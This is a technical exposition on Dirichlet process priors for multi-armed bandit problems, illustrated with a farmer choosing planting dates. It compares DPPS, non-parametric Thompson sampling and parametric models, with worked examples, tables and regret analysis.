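Hjort also discusses choosing $\alpha$ and $F_0$ from data, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. In the easiest case, a farmer has $m$ earlier harvests from the same planting date. The base $F_0$ can then be a smoothed version of the empirical distribution of those harvests, with $\alpha=m$.

If the earlier harvests come from a neighbour's field, they may suggest a base but not how far to trust it. Hjort's approach is to measure how far the new rewards stray from that base. For a continuous $F_0$, treating $F_n$ and $F_0$ as cumulative distribution functions, the expected squared distance is

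$$\mathbb{E}\int (F_n-F_0)^2\,dF_0=\frac{1}{6n}\left(1+\frac{n-1}{\alpha+1}\right).$$

For the rewards 0, 0 and 0.8 and a uniform base, the integral is 0.102. Equating this to the right-hand side gives $\alpha\approx1.4$, though an estimate from three harvests is very rough. If the rewards lie closer to the base than random variation alone would put them, the equation has no solution and the estimate of $\alpha$ is infinite.

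Maximum likelihood is a worse choice here. With a fixed continuous base, the rewards affect the estimate of $\alpha$ only through how many there are and how many distinct values they take. Two distinct values in three harvests give $\alpha=\sqrt2$, close to the other estimate. But if all the yields differ, as precisely measured yields do, the likelihood keeps rising with $\alpha$, so the estimate is infinite even when the yields are far from the base distribution. Hjort calls this dependence on ties strange and prefers to match moments.

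The mean and variance of the base can also be estimated from moments. The expected average of the rewards is the mean of $F_0$, and the expected sample variance is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ times the variance of $F_0$. These formulas assume that the number of rewards was fixed in advance. A bandit agent often abandons an arm after a run of unusually low rewards, so the averages of neglected arms tend to be too low. A base fitted to these averages would be too pessimistic, which is the kind of error the agent is least likely to correct.

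## Choosing actions from the posterior

The best rule for choosing an arm, given the agent's beliefs, is to weigh the reward each arm is likely to give now against what the agent would learn from that reward for later rounds. Clayton and Berry worked out this rule in 1985 for a problem with one unknown arm. The calculation becomes infeasible for problems like the seven planting dates, so practical algorithms use random draws from the posteriors instead.

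### One unknown arm

A farmer has $n$ seasons left and two planting dates. The old date has a known mean yield $\lambda$, and the new date has an unknown reward distribution with prior DP$(\alpha,F_0)$. Let $W_n(\alpha F_0)$ be the largest total reward the farmer can expect. Then

$$W_n(\alpha F_0)=\max\Big\{\mu_0+\mathbb{E}\big[W_{n-1}(\alpha F_0+\delta_X)\big],\ \ \lambda+W_{n-1}(\alpha F_0)\Big\},\qquad W_0=0,$$

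where $\mu_0$ is the mean of $F_0$ and $X$ is a harvest drawn from $F_0$. On the new date, the farmer expects $\mu_0$ this season, adds a unit of weight at the harvest $X$ and continues in the best way from the new posterior. On the old date, the farmer expects $\lambda$ and keeps the same prior.

Take the uniform base with $\alpha=2$ and an old date that yields 5.2 t/ha, or 0.52. The new date has an expected reward of 0.5, so with one season left the farmer should plant on the old date. With two seasons left, the new date is better. After a harvest $X$ its expected reward is $(1+X)/3$, and if that is below 0.52 the farmer can return to the old date. The expected total is

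$$0.5+\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\tfrac{1+X}{3},\,0.52\right)\right]\approx1.052,$$

compared with 1.04 for two seasons on the old date. The farmer stays with the new date if its first harvest is above 5.6 t/ha.

Clayton and Berry showed that a farmer who follows the best rule never needs to go back to the new date after leaving it. A season on the old date teaches nothing about the new one and leaves less time to profit from learning, so if the old date is the better choice now, it will be next season too. For each prior and number of seasons there is also a break-even value, and the new date is the better choice whenever $\lambda$ is below it. They computed these break-even values for a uniform base:

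| Concentration $\alpha$ | 2 seasons left | 3 seasons left | 4 seasons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.634 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.543 | 0.570 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.514 | 0.524 | 0.532 |
| 10 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.518 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.502 |

The new date's expected reward is 0.5 throughout, so the excess over 0.5 measures the value of the chance to learn. With $\alpha=1$ and four seasons left, the farmer should try the new date unless the old one yields more than 5.9 t/ha. With $\alpha=100$, a few harvests can hardly change the farmer's beliefs, so the new date has almost no advantage.

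At $\alpha=0$ every harvest equals the first, so the farmer tries the new date once and then keeps the better of the two dates. The break-even value $\Lambda$ then solves

$$\Lambda=\mu_0+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\Lambda,\,0)\big],$$

which needs only one integral. It also gives a simple rule for other concentrations. If trying the new date was the right choice and the harvest is at least this $\Lambda$, the farmer should plant on the new date again. With four seasons left at the time of the trial, any harvest of at least 6.7 t/ha is good enough. The exact threshold, which Chattopadhyay later called the break-even observation, is lower, at 6.3 t/ha for $\alpha=1$.

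Under a Dirichlet process prior, a large reward from an arm is always a reason to choose it again, but not under every prior. In Clayton and Berry's counterexample, the unknown arm either always gives a reward of 1, or gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent thinks both cases are equally likely. The other arm always gives 2. If the unknown arm's first reward is 1, the agent knows it will always give 1 and should switch. If the first reward is 0, the arm's mean reward is 5, and the agent should stay.

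### Two unknown arms and the effect of the prior weight

*Two-Armed Dirichlet Bandits with Discounting* (Chattopadhyay, 1994) gives both arms Dirichlet process priors and discounts later rewards. The agent may now leave an arm and come back to it, because the other arm can turn out to be worse than expected. The agent should still play the same arm again after a reward above a break-even observation.

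Clayton and Berry conjectured from their table that the break-even value always falls as $\alpha$ grows. Yu (2011), in *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits*, proved this and a more general result for two unknown arms. Raising an arm's concentration while keeping its base distribution fixed never increases the maximum expected total reward. Yu notes that this result extends to more than two arms.

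The proof compares what the agent believes after one reward under a light and a heavy prior. Suppose the concentrations are 2 and 5. After a reward $X$, the total weights are $2F_0+\delta_X$ and $5F_0+\delta_X$. Yu goes from one to the other in two steps:

$$2F_0+\delta_X\ \longrightarrow\ 2.5F_0+0.5\,\delta_X\ \longrightarrow\ 5F_0+\delta_X.$$

Moving half a unit of weight from the reward back to the base makes the agent's beliefs depend less on $X$. This lowers the value on average, because the value is a convex function of how a fixed weight is divided between two points. An agent gains more from beliefs that might move far in either direction than from beliefs that stay in the middle. Doubling all the weights then lowers the value again, by the same theorem applied to a problem with one fewer round.

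Yu also proved that a more spread-out base distribution with the same mean never lowers the value, for the same reason. Both results are about the reward the agent expects under its own prior, so they do not imply that a farmer with a lighter prior will earn more on a given set of planting dates, where the rewards don't depend on the farmer's beliefs.

### Why exact planning becomes infeasible

With continuous rewards, each step of the recursion integrates over the next reward, and the integrand depends on all the rewards so far. Four seasons require three nested integrals. Clayton and Berry considered this computationally demanding and suggested replacing the base distribution with a discrete one close to it, which turns the integrals into sums.

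The sums also grow quickly. If each of $K$ arms has $m$ possible rewards, the agent's beliefs after $t$ rounds depend on $Km$ counts that add up to $t$. With two Bernoulli arms there are about 177,000 possible sets of counts after 100 rounds, which a computer can handle. With seven planting dates and yields rounded to only four values, there are almost $10^{13}$ after 20 rounds.

If the problem never ends and each round's reward counts for a fixed fraction of the previous round's, the agent can evaluate each arm separately. It computes a break-even value for each arm, called the Gittins index, and plays the arm with the largest one. The agent then doesn't have to plan over combinations of arms, but it must still solve the one-armed recursion for every arm over a long horizon. The method doesn't apply to a fixed number of equally important rounds.

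### Dirichlet process posterior sampling

Vashishtha and Maillard's algorithm, Dirichlet process posterior sampling (DPPS), avoids planning altogether. For each arm $k$ the agent chooses a base distribution $F_{0,k}$ and a concentration $\alpha_k$, and starts with an empty list of rewards. In every round it does the following:

1. For each arm, draw a reward distribution $D_k$ from that arm's current posterior. An arm without rewards uses its prior.
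2. Compute the mean of each $D_k$.
3. Play the arm with the largest mean and observe its reward.
4. Add the reward to that arm's list, which raises its concentration by 1 and moves its base distribution towards the new reward. Leave the other arms' posteriors unchanged.

Suppose the farmer is choosing between dates A and B, both with a uniform base and $\alpha=2$. Date A has given 0, 0 and 0.8, so its expected reward is 0.36. Date B has given 0.4 and 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.475. For A, take the draw worked out earlier, with a mean of 0.461. For B, suppose the gamma variables are 1.5 for the prior and 1.2 and 0.3 for the two harvests, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the prior draw has a mean of 0.36, the sampled mean for B is

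$$0.5\times0.36+0.4\times0.4+0.1\times0.5=0.39.$$

The farmer therefore plants on date A, although B has the higher expected reward. If the harvest is 0.3, A's concentration rises from 5 to 6, its expected reward falls from 0.36 to 0.35, and the standard deviation of its sampled mean falls from 0.148 to 0.126. B keeps its concentration of 4 and its two rewards. By a normal approximation, A's chance of getting the larger sampled mean falls from roughly 26% to about 21%.

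DPPS ignores how many rounds are left. If this were the farmer's last season, there would be no reason to learn anything, and B would be the best choice. DPPS would still plant on A about a quarter of the time, for an average loss of about 0.3 t/ha. In the earlier problem with two seasons left and an old date at 0.52, the planner always tries the new date, while DPPS tries it a little less than half the time. Over thousands of rounds these errors matter much less, because the random draws concentrate around the true means as rewards accumulate.

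### Non-parametric Thompson sampling

*Bandit Algorithms Based on Thompson Sampling for Bounded Reward Distributions* (Riou and Honda, 2020) had already proposed a similar algorithm, non-parametric Thompson sampling (NPTS), for rewards between 0 and 1. Each arm's list of rewards starts with one artificial reward of 1. In every round, the agent draws Dir$(1,\dots,1)$ weights for each list, computes the weighted average of the rewards and plays the arm with the largest average. NPTS uses no base distribution or stick-breaking. Riou and Honda proved that its regret is asymptotically the lowest possible for bounded rewards.

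The artificial 1 keeps a good arm from dropping out after a bad start. If a date fails in each of its first $n$ seasons, its score is the weight on the 1, which exceeds $x$ with probability $(1-x)^n$. Against a date with a score of 0.36, it wins 41% of the time after two failures, 11% after five and about 1% after ten. Without the 1, its score would always be zero. Baudry and colleagues call this reward an exploration bonus.

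The bonus must be at least as large as any possible reward, so the agent has to know the upper limit. Baudry and colleagues replaced this bonus with one computed from the data. In their version, the arm with the most plays is the leader, and the agent compares every other arm with the leader's average reward. A challenger wins if its own average is at least as high, or if its randomly weighted average is at least as high once the bonus is included. The agent never has to draw weights for the leader, which has the most rewards to weight. They describe this family of algorithms as a full departure from the Bayesian approach.

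Riou and Honda also give a version that uses a grid of possible rewards. The agent rounds each reward at random to one of the two nearest grid points, with probabilities that keep its mean the same. On a grid of tenths, a yield of 0.37 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 otherwise. The agent then updates a Dirichlet prior over the grid values. With a grid of only 0 and 1, this rounding is the coin flip that converts general rewards to Bernoulli rewards. Belomestny, Ménard and colleagues (2023) proved in *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums* that a grid of about $\log T$ points is enough to keep asymptotic optimality over $T$ rounds. For 10,000 rounds, $\log T$ is about 9, so the agent stores roughly ten counts per arm instead of a list of up to 10,000 rewards.

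### Is NPTS a version of DPPS without a prior?

Riou and Honda wrote that NPTS is "not based on the posterior sampling in the strict sense". Vashishtha and Maillard argue that it is a special case of DPPS in which each arm's posterior is the Bayesian bootstrap, the limit of the Dirichlet process posterior as the concentration goes to zero. They conclude that NPTS cannot use prior knowledge.

Their own listing of NPTS, which starts each arm's list with a 1, does not fit this description. The Bayesian bootstrap gives weight only to observed rewards, and nobody observed the 1. To get the weights of NPTS from the Dirichlet process update rule, start with concentration 1 and a base distribution that puts all its weight on the point 1, written DP$(1,\delta_1)$. After $n$ rewards, the rule gives a total weight of

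$$\delta_1+\delta_{X_1}+\dots+\delta_{X_n},$$

and a draw from the corresponding Dirichlet process puts Dir$(1,\dots,1)$ weights on the $n+1$ points. These are the weights of NPTS. Belomestny and colleagues made this connection in 2023 and concluded that NPTS is a kind of Thompson sampling after all.

For the rewards 0, 0 and 0.8, the three starting points lead to quite different sampled means:

| Starting point | Average sampled mean | Standard deviation | Upper limit of sampled mean |
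|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bootstrap | 0.267 | 0.189 | 0.8 |
| DP(2, uniform) | 0.360 | 0.148 | 1 |
| NPTS | 0.450 | 0.204 | 1 |

NPTS is the most optimistic of the three, and its scores vary the most. It differs even more from the Bayesian bootstrap after a single failed harvest, when the bootstrap mean is always 0 and the NPTS score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Adding artificial rewards is a way of specifying a prior, as in Osband and Van Roy's method, though one can call NPTS a Bayesian bootstrap if the artificial reward counts as data. An agent could express other beliefs by adding different artificial rewards, or several of them, to the list. But with a few artificial rewards of weight 1, it cannot spread a small total weight over the whole reward range, as a continuous base distribution does.

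DP$(1,\delta_1)$ is still not a usable Bayesian prior. Every draw from it is the distribution that always returns 1, so the farmer would be certain of a perfect harvest every year. A first harvest of 0 has probability zero, and so does every harvest near 0. Conditioning on it therefore does not determine a posterior, for the same reason as with a reward of 1.2 under a uniform base on $[0,1]$. The update rule still produces an answer, but Bayes' theorem does not justify it.

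A genuine prior can come arbitrarily close to NPTS. If the starting weight is $\delta_1+\varepsilon F_0$, with $F_0$ uniform and $\varepsilon$ small, all rewards between 0 and 1 are possible, conditioning works, and the posterior weights approach those of NPTS as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the farmer begins 99% sure that the first harvest will be exactly 1. The predictive rule gives a probability of about 1 in 60,000 that the first harvest will be a new value, the second will repeat it and the third will be another new value, as in 0, 0 and 0.8. NPTS can therefore be seen as a limit of DPPS with an extremely optimistic prior rather than no prior. This optimism is useful for exploration even though it is not a realistic belief about harvests.

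### The test with prior information

In the planting-date test of an informative prior described earlier, Vashishtha and Maillard gave the best date a Beta(1, 0.1) base and the other six a uniform one, and compared DPPS with two versions of NPTS. Vashishtha's thesis gives the average regret over 200 runs of 10,000 seasons, measured in rescaled yields:

| Algorithm | Starting information | Regret |
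|---|---|---|
| DPPS | Beta(1, 0.1) base for the best date | 40.31 |
| DPPS | Uniform base for every date | 44.60 |
| NPTS | Artificial reward of 1 for every date | 48.86 |
| NPTS | 1 for the best date, 0.01 for the others | 49.90 |

The figure for DPPS with a uniform base comes from a separate experiment on the same problem. The favourable base lowered the regret of DPPS by about 10%, which suggests that only about half of the gap between informed DPPS and NPTS is due to the information in the base.

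A prior worth two observations can have an effect for many harvests. Compared with a uniform base, the Beta(1, 0.1) base raises the best date's expected reward after $n$ harvests by about $0.82/(n+2)$. If a reward of 1 stands for 10 t/ha, the runner-up in the four-date table is 0.0043 worse than the best date. The increase is larger than this gap until the farmer has planted on the best date about 190 times.

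The reported regret of 49.90 for informed NPTS does not fit the description of the experiment. If each of the other six lists started with only the reward 0.01, their scores would be exactly 0.01 in every round. The best date would start with a score of 1, which could later fall below 0.01 only if nearly all the random weight landed on failed harvests. The agent would therefore plant on the best date almost every time, and its regret would be close to zero. Perhaps the program kept the usual artificial reward of 1 in every list and added the new rewards to it, which would change the behaviour only slightly. Either way, the experiment does not show that NPTS is unable to use prior information. The starting rewards, as described, amount to a much stronger and riskier belief than the Beta(1, 0.1) base.

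Good prior information should help. For example, *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) gives much better guarantees for Thompson sampling under some informative priors. But the planting-date test covers only a correct hint about the best arm, at a single concentration. A larger concentration would make a correct hint more helpful, but it would also make a wrong one harder to overcome.

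## Comparison with parametric models

An agent that models rewards with a Bernoulli or Gaussian distribution learns quickly if the rewards come from that family. Otherwise, it may misjudge an arm's mean or, more often, how uncertain that mean is. A Dirichlet process prior avoids both errors given enough data, but the agent learns somewhat more slowly when the parametric family is correct.

### Where a wrong model ends up

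Suppose the agent assumes that rewards have density $q_\theta$ for some unknown $\theta$. After $n$ rewards, Bayes' rule has multiplied the prior density at $\theta$ by $\exp(\sum_i \log q_\theta(X_i))$. The sum grows like $n$ times the expected log density, so a small difference in that expectation becomes an exponentially large difference in posterior weight. The posterior therefore piles up on the $\theta$ with the largest expected log density. This $\theta$ also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true reward density $p$,

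$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(X)-\log q_\theta(X)\big],$$

because only the second term depends on $\theta$.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) studies how the posterior behaves as the sample grows when the model is wrong, and gives an example in which it never settles on one distribution. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that in infinite-dimensional models, too, the posterior concentrates near the distributions in the model closest to the true one, and gives the rate. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that a larger sample generally does not remove the effect of a wrong family, though it does reduce the influence of a poor prior.

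Take a planting date that fails completely in 40% of seasons and yields 6 t/ha in the others. On the scale where 1 stands for 10 t/ha, its rewards are 0 and 0.6, with mean 0.36 and standard deviation 0.294. A farmer who assumes Gaussian yields with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ has the expected log density

$$-\frac{s^2+(\mu-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the true mean and standard deviation. The maximum is at $\theta=\mu$ for any $\sigma$, so the farmer finds the right mean, 0.36, although the yields look nothing like a Gaussian. (The divergence itself is infinite here, because the yields have spikes and a Gaussian does not, but the expected log density still ranks the candidates.) Bernoulli, Poisson and exponential models also recover the mean, because they all estimate it by the average reward.

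Other families can fail to recover the mean. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, has a log density proportional to $-|x-\theta|$, so the best-fitting $\theta$ is the median. For the unreliable planting date, the median is 0.6 t/ha. If another date yields a steady 5 t/ha every year, a farmer with a Laplace model ends up planting on the steady date every season and loses an average of 1.4 t/ha per season compared with the unreliable date.

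### Too little or too much exploration

Even when a fixed-variance Gaussian model estimates the mean correctly, it misstates the uncertainty. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the mean after $n$ rewards is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, while the standard deviation of the average reward is $s/\sqrt n$. The table shows the effect for the unreliable date after 25 harvests, 10 of them failures. The last column shows how often, in large samples, a 95% posterior interval contains the true mean.

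| Model | Standard deviation of sampled mean | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.020 | 50% |
| Gaussian, $\sigma=0.294$ (correct) | 0.059 | 95% |
| Gaussian, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.100 | 99.9% |
| Dirichlet process, $\alpha=2$, uniform base | 0.056 | 95% |

Similar errors appear in other models. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) gives an example in which the model targets the right parameter but has the wrong scale, and its 95% interval covers the parameter only about 56% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that the intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution.

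In a bandit problem, intervals that are too narrow are the more dangerous error. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied two Gaussian arms whose true standard deviation $s$ is larger than the $\sigma$ that the agent assumes. Their result covers Gaussian Thompson sampling, and the following rough argument gives the rate. Suppose the better arm starts badly and its first $n$ rewards average $z$, far below the mean $\mu_2$ of the worse arm. If the better arm has mean $\mu_1$, this happens with probability of about

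$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n(\mu_1-z)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The agent then returns to the better arm only after about

$$x=\exp\!\left(\frac{n(\mu_2-z)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

rounds. For very low $z$ the two squared distances are nearly the same, so the probability of staying away for $x$ rounds is roughly $x^{-\sigma^2/s^2}$.

When the assumed standard deviation $\sigma$ equals the true value $s$, this probability is $1/x$, and summing it over $T$ rounds shows that the number of wasted plays grows like $\log T$. When $\sigma$ is smaller than $s$, the number grows roughly like $T^{1-\sigma^2/s^2}$. For an agent that assumes half the true standard deviation, this is $T^{3/4}$, so a horizon ten times as long leads to almost six times as many wasted plays. Fan and Glynn show that even slightly understating the variance makes regret grow faster than logarithmically.

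Overstating the variance is safer than understating it, but it makes the agent explore more than necessary. In the long run a Gaussian agent plays an arm with gap $\Delta$ about $(2\sigma^2/\Delta^2)\log T$ times, where $\sigma$ is the assumed standard deviation. With $\sigma=0.5$, the largest standard deviation possible for rewards between 0 and 1, the farmer would try the unreliable date almost three times as often as with the correct value.

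Both effects are weaker when arms are nearly equal. *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021) shows that regret then changes continuously with the variances, so a small error in $\sigma$ has little effect. This regime covers gaps of about $s/\sqrt T$, which is 29 kg/ha for a standard deviation of 2.9 t/ha and 10,000 seasons. The gap between the two best planting dates is close to this, at 43 kg/ha. The gaps to the other dates in that table are about ten times larger.

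An agent can also guard against overconfidence by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. For a Gaussian model, this is the same as assuming the variance $\sigma^2/\eta$. In *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors*, Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2023) simulated two Bernoulli arms with means 0.60 and 0.58 for 5,000 rounds. Lowering $\eta$ from 1 to 0.25 raised the average regret from 27.2 to 33.7 but reduced its 95th percentile from 81.9 to 58.9. Lowering $\eta$ widens the posterior without moving its centre, so it would not help the farmer with the Laplace model.

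### Models that link the arms

Wrong models can do more damage when they make joint predictions for several arms. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses Thompson sampling with two candidate models of two Gaussian arms, neither of which has to be correct. Suppose planting date A yields 5 t/ha on average and date B yields 4. One model predicts 8 for A and 4 for B, and the other predicts 5 for A and 7 for B. A farmer who favours the first model plants on A and gets about 5, which supports the second model. The farmer then plants on B and gets about 4, which supports the first. The posterior keeps moving back and forth, so the farmer continues to plant on B in a fixed share of seasons.

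Now suppose the first model predicts 5 t/ha on A and 2 on B, while the second predicts 3 and 4. If the first few harvests favour the second model, the farmer plants on B, gets the predicted 4 t/ha, and never learns that A would have given 5. Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on one model in such cases, and that early chance events determine which one. If it is the wrong one, regret grows in proportion to time, as it does when the posterior never settles.

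DPPS avoids these two traps because a harvest from B changes only B's posterior. A separate Gaussian model for each arm would avoid them too.

### The Dirichlet process posterior with many rewards

A misspecified parametric posterior typically concentrates on the closest distribution in its family, whereas a Dirichlet process posterior converges to the true distribution. Ferguson noted this convergence for the posterior mean. Individual draws converge as well, because the posterior variance of the probability of any set is at most $1/(4(\alpha+n+1))$. This convergence holds for cumulative distribution functions and means of bounded rewards, but not for densities, because the draws are discrete.

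Ray and van der Vaart (2020), in *On the Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Dirichlet process*, show what the uncertainty looks like in large samples. The argument starts from the split of a posterior draw into a prior draw, with weight $W_0$ and mean $m_0$, and the observed rewards. Let $\bar X$ be the average reward and $E_1,\dots,E_n$ the gamma variables of shape 1 from the sampling recipe. The random mean $m$ then satisfies

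$$\sqrt n\,(m-\bar X)=\sqrt n\,W_0\left(m_0-\frac{\sum_i E_iX_i}{\sum_i E_i}\right)+\frac{1}{\bar E}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n (E_i-1)(X_i-\bar X),$$

where $\bar E$ is the average of the $E_i$. The prior's weight $W_0$ shrinks like $1/n$, so the first term vanishes. The second is a sum of independent terms with mean zero, because each $E_i-1$ has mean 0 and variance 1. By the central limit theorem it becomes normal with variance $s^2$. The random mean is therefore approximately normal around the sample mean with variance $s^2/n$.

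This argument needs rewards with finite variance and a base distribution with a finite mean. The agent does not have to know $s$ or the shape of the distribution, since it can estimate both from the observed rewards. Ray and van der Vaart prove a similar result for the whole cumulative distribution function, with an error of order $\log n/\sqrt n$. So for large $n$, the farmer's uncertainty about the chance of a harvest below 1 t/ha is also about right.

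A Gaussian model that learns its variance also learns the correct mean. The Gaussian closest to the true reward distribution has the same mean and variance, so the model's posterior standard deviation for the mean also approaches $s/\sqrt n$. This makes it a much stronger competitor to the Dirichlet process than a Gaussian model with a fixed variance. It differs from the Dirichlet process mainly in small samples and rare events, which the normal approximation describes poorly, and in its beliefs about anything other than the mean.

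### Four simulations

Vashishtha and Maillard compared DPPS with other algorithms over 10,000 rounds, and Vashishtha's thesis gives the final average regrets:

| Problem | UCB | Beta–Bernoulli Thompson sampling | DPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Bernoulli arms | 323.3 | 110.6 | 109.5 |
| Six Beta arms | 325.2 | 119.8 | 29.0 |
| Seven planting dates | 252.8 | 145.7 | 44.6 |
| Seven Gaussian arms | 205.6 | not run | 38.3 |

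Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the largest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent plays the arm more often. On the Beta arms and the planting dates, Beta–Bernoulli sampling used a coin flip to turn each reward into a 0 or a 1.

The Bernoulli and Beta arms have the same means: 0.3, 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.52 and 0.55. In these problems and on the planting dates, DPPS used a uniform base, Thompson sampling used a Beta(1,1) prior, and the results were averaged over 200 runs. For the Gaussian arms, the means were draws from N(0, 0.5) and the standard deviations were absolute values of draws from the same distribution. The Gaussian results are averages over 100 runs on a single set of arms, with N(0, 0.5) as the base for DPPS. DPPS had $\alpha=2$ throughout.

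The authors call the Bernoulli result impressive because DPPS matched Thompson sampling without knowing that the rewards were Bernoulli. The choice of prior explains most of it. After $s$ successes in $n$ plays, the posterior mean under DPPS is

$$\frac{2\times0.5+s}{2+n}=\frac{1+s}{2+n},$$

which is the posterior mean under Beta(1,1). Only the spread of the sampled means differs. The standard deviation is 0.167 for DPPS and 0.289 for Beta(1,1) before any data, but after five successes in ten plays it is 0.131 and 0.139. The two algorithms are almost the same from then on.

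The Beta arms show the advantage of using the rewards directly. These arms have a "scale factor of 5". If this means that the two Beta parameters add up to 5, an arm with mean $m$ has variance $m(1-m)/6$, a sixth of the variance of a Bernoulli arm with that mean. The coin flip in Thompson sampling restores the full Bernoulli variance, so the algorithm gains nothing from the less noisy rewards. After 100 plays of an arm with mean 0.5, the sampled mean has a standard deviation of about 0.05 under Thompson sampling and about 0.02 under DPPS.

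The regret of DPPS fell by a factor of 3.8 from the Bernoulli arms to the Beta arms, which fits this reading. Regret is roughly proportional to the variance when the agent has time to tell the arms apart, which would give a factor of 6. It is roughly proportional to the standard deviation when the arms are too close for that, which would give a factor of 2.4. The gaps range from 0.03 to 0.25, so a value in between is plausible. The regret of UCB hardly changed because its standard bonus, $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ in round $t$, does not depend on the observed variance. This bonus suits rewards with a standard deviation of 1, twice the maximum for rewards between 0 and 1.

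The table also gives a rough idea of the simulation error. The coin flip keeps each arm's mean, so Thompson sampling faces the same problem on the Beta arms as on the Bernoulli arms, and its expected regret must be the same. The reported figures, however, are 110.6 and 119.8. Unless the two programs differed in some other way, an 8% difference can be noise. The 1% advantage of DPPS on the Bernoulli arms is therefore not evidence that it performs better. Its 9% advantage over NPTS on the planting dates is also hard to distinguish from chance, but its advantage over the coin-flip method is far too large to be noise.

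The comparisons with parametric models are weaker than they look because the baselines ignore the variance of the rewards. No experiment includes a Gaussian model that learns its variance or a version of UCB with a variance-based bonus. This omission matters most for the Gaussian arms, where the Gaussian model would have been correct and has a conjugate prior for the unknown mean and variance. UCB was the only competitor there. DPPS also used the distribution that generated the means as its base distribution, and UCB had no way to use this information. On the planting dates, the result for NPTS suggests that most of the gain comes from using the yields directly rather than from the Dirichlet process prior.

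### What the flexibility costs

If the agent knows the right family, it can often learn from fewer rewards. For Laplace rewards, the sample median is the best estimate of the mean in large samples, with half the variance of the sample average. A Dirichlet process posterior follows the sample average, so it needs about twice as many rewards for the same precision. But assuming Laplace rewards led the farmer to the wrong date when the yields were not Laplace. For the Beta arms, the gain is small. An agent that knew the family and the sum of the parameters could reduce the variance of its estimate by only about 2% for an arm with mean 0.5.

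Fan and Glynn prove a general form of this trade-off. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of reward distributions that the agent considers possible, and consider any algorithm whose number of inferior plays grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on every problem built from $\mathcal M$. In the long run, such an algorithm must play an inferior arm with distribution $P$ at least

$$\frac{\log T}{D}\ \text{times},\qquad D=\inf\{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q):Q\in\mathcal M,\ \text{mean of }Q>\mu^*\}.$$

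The agent has to rule out every $Q$ in $\mathcal M$ that would make the arm the best. Enlarging $\mathcal M$ can only add such alternatives, so $D$ cannot rise and the required number of plays cannot fall.

For Gaussian arms with known variance, $D=\Delta^2/(2s^2)$. If the variance is unknown, the closest alternative has a larger variance as well as a larger mean, and $D=\tfrac12\ln(1+\Delta^2/s^2)$. Not knowing the variance means the agent must play the inferior arm 44% more often when the gap is one standard deviation, but only 0.5% more often when the gap is a tenth of a standard deviation.

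If the arms are Bernoulli, enlarging $\mathcal M$ from the Bernoulli distributions to all distributions on $[0,1]$ leaves $D$ unchanged, because the closest alternative is still a Bernoulli distribution. If $\mathcal M$ instead contains every distribution with a finite mean, moving a tiny probability to a large enough reward makes any arm the best one while hardly changing its distribution. Then $D=0$, and no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret on all such problems. A nonparametric agent therefore needs some restriction on the rewards, such as a known upper limit.

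Rare large rewards are a problem in practice as well. Suppose the logarithm of the reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The mean reward is about 7.4, and half of it comes from rewards above 55, which make up 2.3% of all rewards. With 20 rewards, there is a 63% chance that none is above 55. Their average is then typically below 4, and the Dirichlet process posterior for the mean reward is centred near that average if the concentration is small and the base distribution favours modest rewards. Means sampled from this posterior also vary too little, because their spread depends on the rewards seen so far. The finite-variance condition holds here, but 20 rewards are far too few for the normal approximation.

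A model that assumes this family and knows the standard deviation of the logarithm can infer the large rewards from the ordinary ones. After 20 rewards, its estimate of the mean is usually within a factor of about 1.6. However, this inference depends on the assumed shape of the tail, and if rewards above 20 never occur, it gives a mean that is much too high. The agent cannot fix the problem simply by choosing a heavy-tailed base, because Dirichlet process draws have light tails.

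The agent also has to store every distinct reward, whereas a Gaussian model that learns its variance needs only the count, the sum and the sum of squares. Those three numbers are not enough if a farmer later wants to know about bad years. For the date that fails in 40% of seasons, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance puts the average yield over the worst fifth of seasons at −0.5 t/ha, while the stored yields give the correct average of zero.

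## Regret guarantees

A simulation measures regret on one problem, while a theorem can bound it for a whole class of problems. Vashishtha and Maillard give such a bound for DPPS. With $K$ arms, $T$ rounds, and rewards and base distributions that are $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, their theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\sigma\sqrt{2KT\log K},$$

where the expectation also averages over problems drawn from the agent's prior. The proof has a gap when rewards are unbounded, but it works for rewards between 0 and 1. The main guarantee for NPTS is of a different kind, because it holds for every fixed problem with bounded rewards.

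### The information-ratio argument

The proof follows Russo and Van Roy (2014), *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*. The idea is that Thompson sampling loses a lot of reward only in rounds where the agent also learns a lot about which arm is best, and the total amount it can learn about this is limited.

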